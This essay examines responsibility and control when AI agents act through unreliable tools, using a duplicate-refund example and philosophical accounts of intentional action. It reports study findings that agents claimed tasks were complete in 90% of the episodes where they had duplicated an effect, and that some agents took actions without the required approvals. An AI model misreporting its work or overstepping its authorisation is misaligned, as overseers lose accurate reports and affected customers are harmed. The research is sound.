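# Agency and responsibility when AI agents act through unreliable tools and uncertain environments

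## How an AI agent's action can fail, and what it means to be responsible

An AI agent is a system that uses a model, today usually a large language model, to choose actions and carries them out through software tools or machines. It may change a booking, update an insurance claim, move money or steer a vehicle. The term comes from computer science and leaves open whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense, something that acts on purpose. A developer builds the system, a deployer puts it to work, and a user gives it a task. When one of its actions goes wrong, people ask whether the system had enough control over the result for the action to count as its own, and which of these parties has to answer for the damage. Both questions are hard when the same command can succeed once and fail the next time.

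### The action cycle

An AI agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a customer's message or a screenshot, and its model produces the next action. If that action is a tool call (a command to outside software), the software runs it and returns a result or an error. The agent adds this output to the record of everything so far, and the model uses that record to choose the next action.

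*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) models this loop for business work such as refunds and insurance claims, using a standard mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP includes a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. Here, the state consists of the contents of the company's database and the private facts of a simulated customer. The AI agent never reads the state directly and sees only messages and tool results. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to agents that click and type on a desktop. Its rule is T: S × A → Δ(S), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The same click in the same state can therefore lead to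 different next states.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) call a tool atomic if its response accurately reports how the action changed the state of the world. They argue that most agent software assumes tools are atomic, but that real services often violate this assumption because the action's effect and the response are separate events, and either can occur without the other.

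### A refund that must happen exactly once

In an invented case, an online marketplace uses an AI agent to refund customers out of sellers' balances, and the agent must refund each order exactly once. The payment tool times out in 5% of calls, meaning no reply arrives in the time allowed. In four out of five timeouts, the refund went through and only the reply was lost, while in the other, no refund was made. A second call always works.

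Out of 10,000 refund calls, 500 time out, 400 of them after the refund has gone through. An agent that retries every timed-out call pays those 400 customers twice, or 4% of all refunds. It could instead check the ledger, the marketplace's list of completed payments, and retry only if the refund is missing there. If the ledger omits one in ten completed refunds and never lists one that did not happen, the agent pays 40 customers twice, or 0.4%.

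| What the agent does after a timeout | Paid once | Paid twice | Not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Retries blindly | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Checks the ledger, retries if the refund is missing | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

An agent that does nothing settles more orders correctly than one that retries blindly, but it leaves 100 customers without their money. The careful agent still makes mistakes. It retries the 140 times that the ledger shows no refund, but in 40 of those cases (2 in 7) the money has already moved.

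Better checking cannot always close that gap. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing two situations: in one the timed-out request never runs, and in the other it runs late. Until the late request takes effect and becomes visible, every check returns the same answer in both. An agent that is certain to finish the job in the first situation must eventually resend the request. If the delay in the second situation is long enough, the agent resends there too, and the action happens twice. If the agent knew the maximum delay, it could avoid this by waiting that long before deciding whether to resend. An idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the service carry it out at most once, would also solve the problem. With a key that the payment tool honours, double payments in the marketplace fall to zero. The people who build or buy the tool decide whether it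 accepts keys, which is relevant to who should be held responsible for a double payment.

### Where the failure comes from

Some of the variation comes from the model's own choices. Language models usually pick each word at random, weighted by probability, so a model may respond to the same timeout by checking the ledger on one run and retrying blindly on the next. Setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable word, doesn't always make it more consistent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with three smaller open models on a set of desktop tasks, two became more consistent and the third, a Qwen model, got worse. The Qwen model succeeded in 29% of runs on average but completed only 17% of tasks in all three attempts.

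The wording of a prompt can also affect an agent's choice. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out call, its valid idempotency key and a second, useless key. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the useless key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt described it as a "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models chose correctly every time, and the test covered only four software tasks, so the result shows that such sensitivity exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

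Tool faults are failures of the software to do, or to report, what its interface promises. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues list four:

- a timeout after the request has gone out;
- delayed visibility, where a lookup does not yet show a completed change (the ledger's one miss in ten);
- partial success, where only some of the intended changes happen;
- a stale conflict, where someone else has altered the record since the agent last read it.

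A tool can return an ordinary success code when an action has only partly succeeded. This is a silent failure, a result that looks normal but does not match what happened, and nothing in the reply prompts the agent to check.

Even with perfect tools, an agent would still face chance in its environment. Customers answer the same question differently, and screens do not always look alike. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61% to 56%. A POMDP models a lost reply from a payment service and an unpredictable customer in the same way, as probabilities. The difference between them matters for responsibility, because somebody runs the payment service and could repair it.

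Other failures don't depend on randomness. An instruction may be unclear. For example, "refund my order" could mean one item or both if the customer ordered two and complained about one. Or the agent may lack a deciding fact, as in the tasks of Li and colleagues, where the simulated customer discloses some facts only if the agent asks. In the desktop tests, clearer instructions raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts from 45% to 58%, although the researchers wrote them using the test's own scoring script, an advantage few real users have. Even so, some failures that seem to come from an unreliable agent come from unclear instructions, and the person who gave those instructions contributed to the failure.

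An agent can also carry out an action exactly as planned without authorisation. Suppose the marketplace's agent pays a refund once, to the right customer, but without the manager's approval that the rules required. Li and colleagues built their tests to catch such actions. In one type of task, an employee of an online bank requests access to an internal application, and the agent must verify the employee's role and the required approvals before granting it. A valid tool call that grants access without them counts as a failure. In the study of duplicate actions, Li likewise counts unrequested writes and damage to other records separately from duplicates. Making the agent more reliable would not fix this problem, because it would repeat the unauthorised action more consistently.

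### Causing, answering, blame and liability

The word "responsible" can describe several relations between a person and a harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) and *Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013) both start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as an engineer's duty to test the refund agent before release. Neglecting such a duty is a common way to become responsible in the other senses.

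Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. This test is easy to meet: the lost reply, the agent's retry and the marketplace's decision to use a tool without keys are all causes of the double payment. In Porter and colleagues' framework, AI systems can therefore be causes, and can also have tasks. They cannot be morally or legally responsible, because no legal system treats them as persons and because, according to Porter and colleagues, they cannot choose not to act as they do. The second reason is more an assumption than an argument, and whether it is true depends on what choosing requires.

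*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) further divides the causal question among the coordinating software, the language model that recommends actions, and the outside tools. It makes the coordinating software responsible for accepting the model's recommendations and for rejecting false tool results. This division helps trace a fault, but the duty to reject false results doesn't help in the refund case. A timeout contains no claim for the software to reject, and a missing ledger entry looks the same whether or not the money has moved.

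Having to answer for a harm comes before blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a driver who has run into your parked car. You can demand an explanation at once, and criticise the driver for walking off without giving one. But you cannot yet blame the driver for the collision, because they may have swerved to avoid a child or their steering may have failed. A good explanation blocks blame, though the driver still owed you one. The driver may still be to blame if the steering failed because they never had the car checked. Similarly, the marketplace owes a seller an explanation when the seller asks why the same refund left the account twice. It can answer that the payment service lost a reply, but that is a poor excuse if the marketplace knew that 5% of calls time out and let the agent retry without checking whether the first refund had gone through.

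Legal liability is a duty to compensate or undergo punishment, and it can exist without blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* cites an offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without knowing, or being able to know, that the pollution is happening. The article calls such convictions unjust because they censure the offender. That objection is weaker against an order to repay a seller, which need not censure anyone. Britain's Food Safety Act 1990 takes a middle course. A shopkeeper who sells unsafe food must answer for it without any proof of fault, but avoids conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions.

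*What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible, as employers sometimes are for their employees, without having contributed causally. Vicarious liability therefore looks like an exception to Porter and colleagues' view that causation is necessary for legal liability.

### The two conditions on blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and enough awareness of what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic, or knowledge, condition. A visitor who breaks a vase because a running child knocked her into it fails the control condition. If she opens a door and hits a vase that somebody has just put behind it without her knowledge, she fails the knowledge condition.

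The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one standard account, on which control over an action means that the person could have done otherwise. The marketplace chose between a procedure that pays twice in 4% of cases and one that does so in 0.4%, but nobody there could choose which call would time out. It therefore had control over the rate of double payments and very little over any particular one, and it is not obvious which kind of control blame requires. Philosophical theories also differ on how reliable an action must be to count as controlled.

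The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. To be responsible for her injury, John may need to have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow and an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless, unless the mistake was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread. Many writers require only that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable. They disagree on how specific the foresight must be, and the marketplace's defence could depend on that, because it can foresee that some sellers will lose money but not which ones.

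Philosophers also disagree about whether ignorance excuses someone who is at fault for being ignorant. Michael Zimmerman argues that it does, unless the ignorance results from an earlier wrong the person knowingly committed. His view would probably excuse an engineer who copied a default retry setting without thinking about it. Opponents point to a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy. The opponents have the better case when someone's job includes knowing how a payment tool behaves.

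Computers make the relevant knowledge harder to get. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. One operator had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety, and tended to ignore them. Software errors, inadequate testing and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, so investigators found it hard to blame any one person, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. AI agents add a further difficulty because they can give reports that sound fine but are wrong. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. A deployer who reads only such reports will not learn of double payments, but one who knows the 90%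 figure can hardly claim to be surprised by them.

A decision can be unsound even if it turns out well. A blind retry does no harm in one timeout out of five, because the first call did nothing, but Liu and colleagues still score such a retry as unsupported. They accept a retry only if a valid key prevents a duplicate, or if proof shows that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. Their rule would also reject a retry made after checking the marketplace's imperfect ledger. That is probably too strict a standard for blame, since checking the ledger cuts double payments tenfold and leaves no customer unpaid.

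Different parts of the problem need different kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument is needed to establish what control and agency require, and whether a harm can leave nobody to blame. Researchers use formal models to test whether the definitions of attempt, success and blame are consistent with one another. To measure how much control present systems have, they repeat a task to estimate the chance that all k attempts succeed (pass^k), or make tools fail at a known rate and observe how the agent responds. Incident records show what went wrong outside the laboratory, but they usually don't count the cases that went well. Studies of blame show whom people hold responsible, which may differ from who deserves the blame. Courts and statutes determine who pays, often long before anyone has resolved the philosophical questions.

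## How reliable an action must be to count as controlled

A novice who hits the bullseye with her first dart gets what she wanted, but few people would say she hit it intentionally. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, use this example to introduce agentive luck, which stops a success from counting as intentional. Their other example is a person who wants to lose a fair lottery and does. She hasn't lost intentionally either. Novices rarely hit the bullseye, but nearly every lottery ticket loses, so a low success rate can't be the only thing that makes a success lucky.

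Philosophers disagree about what else matters for control. Some measure control by how often a person succeeds. Others also require that success come from skill, and others look at whether she is ready to correct her course.

### Control as a success rate

In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) bases his account of control on plan-states, which are states of mind, such as intentions, that set out something to be done and help to bring it about. A plan-state must belong to the whole person, not just to a part of her such as her visual system. Following the philosopher Myles Brand, Shepherd describes a plan as a set of behaviours, how they depend on one another, and the goals they serve. Two people following the same cake recipe have different plans if one wants a cake and the other wants to test the recipe.

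Shepherd uses the term "approximation" for how closely behaviour matches a plan. Suppose a basketball player intends to sink a shot without the ball touching the rim or backboard. If the ball hits both and drops in, she has come close to her plan. If it bounces out, she is further from it, and if it misses everything, she is further still.

A person has causal potency if, in her circumstances, her plan-state can help cause behaviour that matches the plan to a given degree. Causal potency is easy to have, as Shepherd shows with a batter called Frankie. Frankie has never hit a home run, and in practice he hits the tee more often than the ball. After a film convinces him that he only needs to believe in himself, he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and swings. The ball lands just beyond the fence. His intention helped cause exactly what he intended, so he had perfect potency in those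 circumstances, even though he had only some control over his swing and hardly any over the home run.

Frankie couldn't do it again. If the pitch came in one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or if his muscles were a little more tired, he would almost certainly miss. Shepherd therefore measures control by the success rate over a set of circumstances, in each of which the plan-state plays a causal role:

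control = circumstances in which behaviour reaches the chosen level of match ÷ all circumstances in the set

In Shepherd's example, a darts player called Bill aims at the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, so his control for the bullseye is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control for those wider targets is 0.46 and 0.82. These scores have the same form as those researchers get by making an AI agent repeat a task.

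### Choosing the circumstances

The success rate depends on which circumstances go into the set. Shepherd asks for a set large enough that adding more cases would barely change the rate. A set with only Frankie's home run and one miss would give him a useless success rate of 0.5. Whoever selects the set must also state what stays fixed and what varies, and sometimes by how much and with what probability.

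Even a large set can mislead if it mixes different situations. Shepherd imagines an amateur who throws well in his own pub but badly in others, where unfamiliar surroundings and darts distract him. Suppose he hits his target 80% of the time at home and 26% elsewhere. His overall rate is 53% if he throws half his darts at home, and about 75% if he throws nine in ten there. The two separate rates are more informative than either average, so Shepherd doesn't treat any one set as basic. He compares a person's control to a histogram with many dimensions, and accepts that there may be no clear answer about which of two people has more control.

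Judging a single action is harder. Shepherd gives the example of Tormund, who is both anxious and well rested. Tormund usually does badly when anxious and well when rested, so we would judge his current action differently depending on which fact we used. Shepherd proposes starting from Tormund's actual situation, including both facts, and varying it in the ways that situations of that type normally vary. He calls the resulting situations a comprehensive set.

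Someone still has to decide what counts as a normal variation. Frankie would hit a home run every time if nothing relevant varied, but hardly ever if the pitch varied even slightly. Shepherd points out that people who build causal models of complex systems face the same choice. But two people who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about how much control someone had, because they disagree about what could easily have gone differently.

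Taken literally, the definition also implies that nobody has control if the theorist picks a bad set. It works better as a rule for measuring control. Shepherd himself says that a package of causal properties in the person must explain her success rates.

### Success by the wrong route

Sometimes an intention causes the intended result, but in a way that stops the result from being intentional. Philosophers call this deviant causation. In a case by Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, but the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. Donald Davidson, who made the problem famous, described a climber who intends to kill another by letting go of a rope, and is so unnerved by the intention that he loses his grip. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild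 pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The deviation occurs between the intention and the movement in the glass and rope cases, and between the movement and the result in the pig case.

Davidson held that a person acts with an intention only if her attitudes cause the action "in the right way". According to *Davidson on Pure Intending*, he admitted that he couldn't say what the right way was without, among other things, explaining how people reach decisions.

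Shepherd thinks success rates can fill this gap. On his account, behaviour is non-deviantly caused if it matches the plan about as well as the person normally manages in such circumstances, and if the causal route produces that level of match often enough. A shaking hand does not reliably knock over a glass, so the philosopher's success was deviant.

He tests this account on three kinds of success:

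- **Easy success.** An angel balances on the head of a pin. Its intentions produce only random movements, but any movement will make it fall, so whenever it intends to fall, it does. Shepherd accepts that its falls are non-deviant, because some plans are simply easy to carry out.
- **Rare success.** A person succeeds 4% of the time, and her hits and misses come about by the same route. Shepherd says the route is normal in both cases, though each success owes something to luck.
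- **Strange success.** A basketball player's shots keep bouncing on the rim before dropping in. If such bounces reliably lead to a basket in those circumstances, Shepherd sees nothing deviant about them, however odd they look.

The reply on rare success is the least satisfying. Shepherd's definition requires the route to lead to success with "sufficient frequency", but gives no figure. If 4% can be enough, it is unclear why one in a thousand would not be, and Frankie might succeed that often with his eyes shut. The account shows that someone who succeeds 4% of the time has more control than Frankie, but not at what point between the two an agent begins to control the outcome.

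### Skill and statistically reliable luck

Mele and Paul Moser published an analysis of intentional action in 1994 that Shepherd quotes in full and still considers the most convincing. In simplified form, a person does something intentionally if and only if:

- what she does is an action;
- a plan contained in her intention suitably guides her;
- the process goes roughly as her evidence indicates, or her success shows a suitably reliable skill;
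- her method is a predictably reliable way to succeed, and this depends on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

They illustrate the role of evidence with Ann, who hands out admission slips at a concert hall, red ones to women from one pocket and blue ones to men from the other. One slip in the blue pocket is really white litmus paper, which turns blue when a man called Harry touches it, so he gets the right slip only by coincidence. Shepherd thinks evidence matters only because bad evidence usually makes for bad plans. He describes a high jumper, Harriet, who sees the bar as higher than it is. Her plan is still good despite this false belief, because the mistake makes her clear the bar more reliably.

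The larger disagreement is about luck. Mele and Moser define skill as a greater tendency to succeed, given the intention, than chance alone would provide. In their example, Mike will win $20 if he throws two fair dice and gets anything except a double six, and he throws a seven. His chance of winning was 35 in 36, or about 97% (Shepherd says 92%, but the error doesn't affect his argument). Mele and Moser deny that Mike avoided the double six intentionally, because he had no control over which sides landed face up. They call his success statistically reliable luck, and the lottery player's loss seems to be luck of the same kind.

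Shepherd answers by comparing the dice case to Nash, who makes 92% of his free throws. Some of Nash's misses are his own fault, but sometimes he concentrates and does everything he can, and a normally reliable process still fails. Most actions depend on chance in this way, so Shepherd sees no good reason to treat the dice differently. He admits that this sounds wrong, but suggests that the fixed odds, the hidden process and Mike's inability to intervene mislead our intuitions.

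The comparison leaves out that Nash's 92% chance of scoring would fall sharply if he tried to miss, while Mike's 97% chance of avoiding a double six would stay the same even if he tried to throw one. This suggests that control requires a person to be able to change the odds.

Shepherd rejects that requirement because of Joshua Gert's example of someone who sets off a device with a fixed 92% chance of killing a person. If the device works, whoever set it off seems to have killed intentionally, though they could do nothing to improve the odds. But Gert's killer did raise the chance of a death by setting off the device, just as Mike raised his chance of winning by throwing the dice. Both had control if control only requires raising the odds compared with doing nothing, and neither did if it requires raising them through skill. People who judge the two cases differently may be responding to the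 fact that killing someone is much more serious than winning $20.

### Succeeding at what one usually fails to do

Davidson describes a man who presses hard on a page because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doesn't know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. Davidson says that if he is succeeding, he is making the copies intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, report two objections, both holding that the man's success would be too lucky to be intentional. Michael Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares him to a slow, untrained runner trying for a four-minute mile.

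Davidson's copier is a popular counterexample to the claim that people must know what they are doing to do it intentionally. He is less useful against the claim that intentional success requires a high success rate, because Davidson describes only his confidence, and a copier with serious doubts might still succeed nineteen times out of twenty.

Shepherd and Carter give the example of the baseball player Albert Pujols, who had a batting average of .359 in 2003, meaning that he got a hit in about 36% of his official turns at bat. The average player managed .263. Although Pujols usually failed, they judge that he got many of his hits intentionally, because the hits came from years of practice and close control of his swing. They give a similar example from golf, where professionals sink only about 30% of 12-foot putts. In an everyday example, a man called Jerry always means to lift his rubbish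 bag into the bin without scratching his elbow, but only sometimes succeeds.

They conclude that intentional action is compatible with more nearby failure than knowledge is. Pujols can get a hit intentionally without knowing, as he swings, that he is getting one. John Schwenkler also accepts that people can do something intentionally without being reliable enough to know that they are doing it, but he considers such cases very unusual. Jerry's struggles with the bin suggest that such cases are common.

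The required success rate also depends on the activity. Shepherd and Carter point out that someone who falls off a bicycle in four of ten attempts can't ride one, but a batter can be competent with far fewer than four hits in ten. Even so, they hesitate to call a professional golfer's hole-in-one intentional.

| Result | Chance of success | Is it intentional? |
|---|---|---|
| A professional golfer's hole-in-one | About 1 in 3,000 | Shepherd and Carter are reluctant to say so |
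| A home run by one of the best hitters | Less than 1 in 10 | Yes, according to Shepherd and Carter |
| A base hit by Pujols in 2003 | About 36% | Often, according to Shepherd and Carter |
| Avoiding a double six | About 97% | Mele and Moser say no, Shepherd sees no reason to deny it |

Anyone who accepts both Shepherd and Carter's verdict on Pujols and Mele and Moser's verdict on Mike must give up the idea of a single threshold, since the less likely success is the intentional one. A weaker requirement survives: the person's skill must make success considerably more likely than it would otherwise be. Pujols easily meets it. Frankie doesn't, and it is unclear whether the golfer does, since even a great improvement on an amateur's chance of a hole-in-one leaves it tiny. (An amateur's odds are about 1 in 12,000.)

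### The attempt and its outcome

Perhaps unreliability takes away a person's control over the outcome but not over the attempt. Shepherd retells an example from Mele that separates the two. Someone tells Sol to press either the Q or the P key on a keyboard. Each key contains a truly random device that sometimes stops it from going all the way down, however hard he presses, so Sol never has complete control over whether the key goes down. But he decides which key to press, and Shepherd holds that he can exercise direct control in pressing it, meaning control that doesn't come only from controlling something else.

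Shepherd makes the same distinction for voluntary control, which requires that nobody compels the person and nothing, such as a phobia, stops her from forming the plan. Someone with voluntary control may still fail, or succeed only by luck. In both cases, Shepherd says, she exercised voluntary control in trying to bring about the result, but not in bringing it about.

This works for Sol because chance enters only after he has done his part. It doesn't work for the climber, whose nerves loosened his grip before he could act on his intention, so he never made the attempt he had in mind. Unreliable nerves or muscles, unlike an unreliable key, can take away control of the attempt itself.

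The proposal also understates what a person can achieve with a low success rate. Pujols usually fails to get a hit, but when he gets one, he has done more than try. Unreliability reduces control over an outcome by degrees, and sometimes leaves enough for the success to be intentional.

Still, the distinction matters for blame. The person who sets off Gert's device has tried to kill someone, whether or not the device works. Similarly, the marketplace in the refund example can be at fault for choosing a careless procedure, even though it couldn't choose which calls would time out.

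### Guidance and readiness to correct

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt proposed a different account, which *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) defends. On this account, a bodily movement is an action when the person guides it as it happens, whatever caused it. Purposive behaviour adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise push it off course, and it is the person's action when she herself guides the adjustments. Her pupils also adjust when they widen in dim light, but she doesn't guide this adjustment, so it isn't something she does.

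She doesn't have to correct anything. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill at a speed and in a direction he is happy with. He never touches the controls, but he guides the car because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively.

Di Nucci uses this idea against theories that define action by its mental causes. He says the cases of the climber and the wild pigs are convincing counterexamples because nobody in them is in control. Shepherd agrees that action requires control, but his definition of control includes a causal role for the person's plan. Di Nucci thinks mental states may well play some causal role, but denies that having the right mental causes is what makes something an action.

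If Frankfurt is right, a good record might matter only as a sign that the person can correct what she is doing. This would explain several of the earlier verdicts. With his eyes shut, Frankie couldn't adjust his swing to the pitch. Mike couldn't influence the dice once he had thrown them, and the angel couldn't direct its movements at all.

But nobody can correct a dart after letting go of it. Frankfurt's account is about bodily movements, so he could say that the thrower guides her arm and not the dart. That leaves open whether she hit the bullseye intentionally, and her success rate seems relevant to that. Readiness to correct also isn't enough if the corrections rarely work. A driver whose brakes fail nine times out of ten may be prepared to stop, but he has little control over whether he does. How effective his corrections are depends on how often they succeed when something goes wrong,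 which is a success rate of the kind Shepherd measures.

Correction is therefore one way of being reliable, but an agent's ability to correct is easy to miss when nothing goes wrong. Suppose two drivers, one awake and one asleep, have each coasted down the same empty hill a hundred times without an accident. If a dog ran into the road, only the awake driver could brake. Shepherd's measure can capture this difference only if its set of circumstances includes such events.

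The two accounts differ about an archer called Robin. In Shepherd's example, Robin shoots at a target around a bend. A swirling wind he doesn't know about pushes the arrow off course, and then its tail grazes a tree that puts it back on course. Robin doesn't make this correction and couldn't have. Ernest Sosa says of a similar archer that his success doesn't manifest his competence in the right way. Sosa treats manifestation as a basic relation that we recognise by intuition and can't define further. Shepherd replies that Robin hits the target intentionally if the wind and the tree always work like this in those circumstances, but is just lucky if the wind could easily have blown differently.

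Frankfurt's guidance account is also in tension with his 1969 argument that a person can be responsible for an action even if she couldn't have done otherwise. In his example, a bystander is ready to force her to act if she shows signs of choosing differently, but never needs to step in. In a separate essay on Frankfurt, Di Nucci argues that this example works only if we reject the guidance account. Guidance requires the person to be able to intervene in what she is doing, and the bystander seems to take that ability away. A defender of Frankfurt could answer that the bystander only prevents her from abandoning her plan, and that she can still correct her movements while she carries it out, which is all the control the coasting driver needs over his car.

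### What arguments from cases can settle

One good counterexample refutes a general claim. If Pujols gets even one of his hits intentionally, intentional success doesn't require better-than-even odds. If Mike doesn't avoid the double six intentionally, a 97% chance of success isn't sufficient for intentional success. But each argument depends on a judgement about its case, and people disagree about the dice, the archer and the carbon copier. Cases are also a poor way to find a threshold, because most people have clear views about Frankie and about a professional's free throw, but few have a firm view about whether 4% is enough.

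Philosophers also disagree about how much weight intuitions deserve. Mele and Moser arrived at their analysis by working through puzzling cases, so a verdict that most people reject would count against it. Shepherd says he is trying to build useful concepts and is willing to depart from ordinary usage. That makes his verdict on the dice easier to defend but limits what follows from it, because someone who asks whether a harm was intentional in order to decide whom to blame may be using the ordinary concept. Di Nucci relies heavily on the intuition that action requires control, but concedes that having this intuition doesn't prove that a theory of action must include it.

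The theories philosophers already hold may also bias their judgements. Pavese and colleagues tested their cases on people outside philosophy for this reason. Quillien, in *Luck and Intentional Action*, proposes that people rate chancy successes as less intentional because they see the person's desire as only a weak cause of the result. Even if surveys show that many people share a judgement, it may still be wrong, since most people could be misled about Mike's dice in the way Shepherd suspects.

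## Whether AI systems that act through tools are agents

The batters and darts players in the debate about control are plainly agents, so philosophers can ask directly how much control they had. But it is uncertain whether an AI agent acts at all or is only something that people use to act. Wong (2025) complains that scholars give reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but simply assume that these systems can act.

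Agency requires much less than moral agency. An agent pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. A moral agent, in the usual sense, can also recognise moral demands, so it makes sense to blame it for ignoring them. A dog that takes a sausage from the table is an agent but not a moral agent, because it can't recognise that stealing is wrong.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) set minimal conditions for agency: a system must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state. A system could meet these conditions without having a mind, and even if it got everything wrong.

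Floridi and Sanders add that a system has these features only at a "level of abstraction", meaning the set of details an observer chooses to look at. Suppose a refund agent keeps notes, and on Monday it writes itself a reminder to check the ledger before resending a payment. An employee who watches it on Tuesday would say it has changed its rules. A developer who can see that the model and the software around it are unchanged would say it is applying one fixed rule to a longer record. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency depends on the level, but this means that two people can disagree about whether the system is an agent without either being wrong about how it works.

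*AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) extends the idea to language models. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of one of Floridi's lectures, describes AI as a new kind of agency, in which systems act effectively and solve problems without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Success matters more here than in the 2004 account. If effective action is the evidence that a system is an agent, a system that usually fails has a weaker claim to be one.

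Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objects that ChatGPT isn't a free-standing system. This is a good objection to the idea that ChatGPT improves by itself, since people decide when to retrain it and on what. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a system acts once it is running.

### Beliefs, goals and the comparison with companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. His example is going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. If somebody has finished the tea, he comes back without any, but he has still acted on his belief and desire, so on this account he is an agent even when he fails.

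List supports the view that AI systems can be agents by comparing them with companies. Economists explain what a company does by treating it as something that pursues profit. List argues that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that the agency is real. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument doesn't extend to the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. List also suggests that a company is a special case of AI, one that runs on people instead of electronics. He allows that some weaker AI systems may be better viewed as advanced tools.

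The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further and counts anything as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by treating it as one. List treats this predictability only as evidence of agency. If a system is too erratic to predict this way, it is not an agent by Dennett's test, but on List's view it could still be an agent even though we would have no grounds for believing so.

Unpredictability weakens the case for calling an AI system an agent when it comes from the system's own choices, but not when it comes from its tools. If a payment tool fails at random and the system keeps working to get each customer paid once, its goal still explains what it does. The goal explains much less if the system's own choices are erratic. For instance, GPT-5.6 Luna's choice between a valid and a useless idempotency key depended heavily on what the prompt called the useless one, and no sensible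 goal accounts for that.

### Learning from what an action did

Some philosophers judge whether a system is an agent by how it came to behave as it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with correct answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Both produce systems that respond selectively to inputs, which is all that the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency require. But Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for. It produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode, and he counts only these systems as agents. A refund system trained this way could learn to check the ledger, even though checking it issues no refund, because the result helps the system choose what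 to do next.

This test is awkward to apply to current AI agents. Their models first learn to predict text, and many then go through reinforcement learning. Under the test, two systems that behave identically could differ in agency because their developers trained them differently. A reinforcement learner needs some failures to learn from, but silent failures are more damaging. If a payment tool pays twice but reports success, and the reward depends on that report, training will reinforce the mistake.

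Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the available actions;
- having goals and using resources to pursue them;
- assigning expected values to the available actions;
- choosing and starting an action on that basis;
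- planning sequences of actions and monitoring progress;
- learning from mismatches between what it expected and what happened;
- doing all this more or less without outside control.

They don't combine these into one score. A sponge larva that swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both have low agency profiles. They are still agents to some degree, unlike a grain of sand that the current carries along the larva's path. Chai and Railton say that early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts. They contrast this with a tool-using agent that, when asked to buy a cinema ticket, looks up showtimes and reviews without being told to, considers the user's preferences and buys the ticket.

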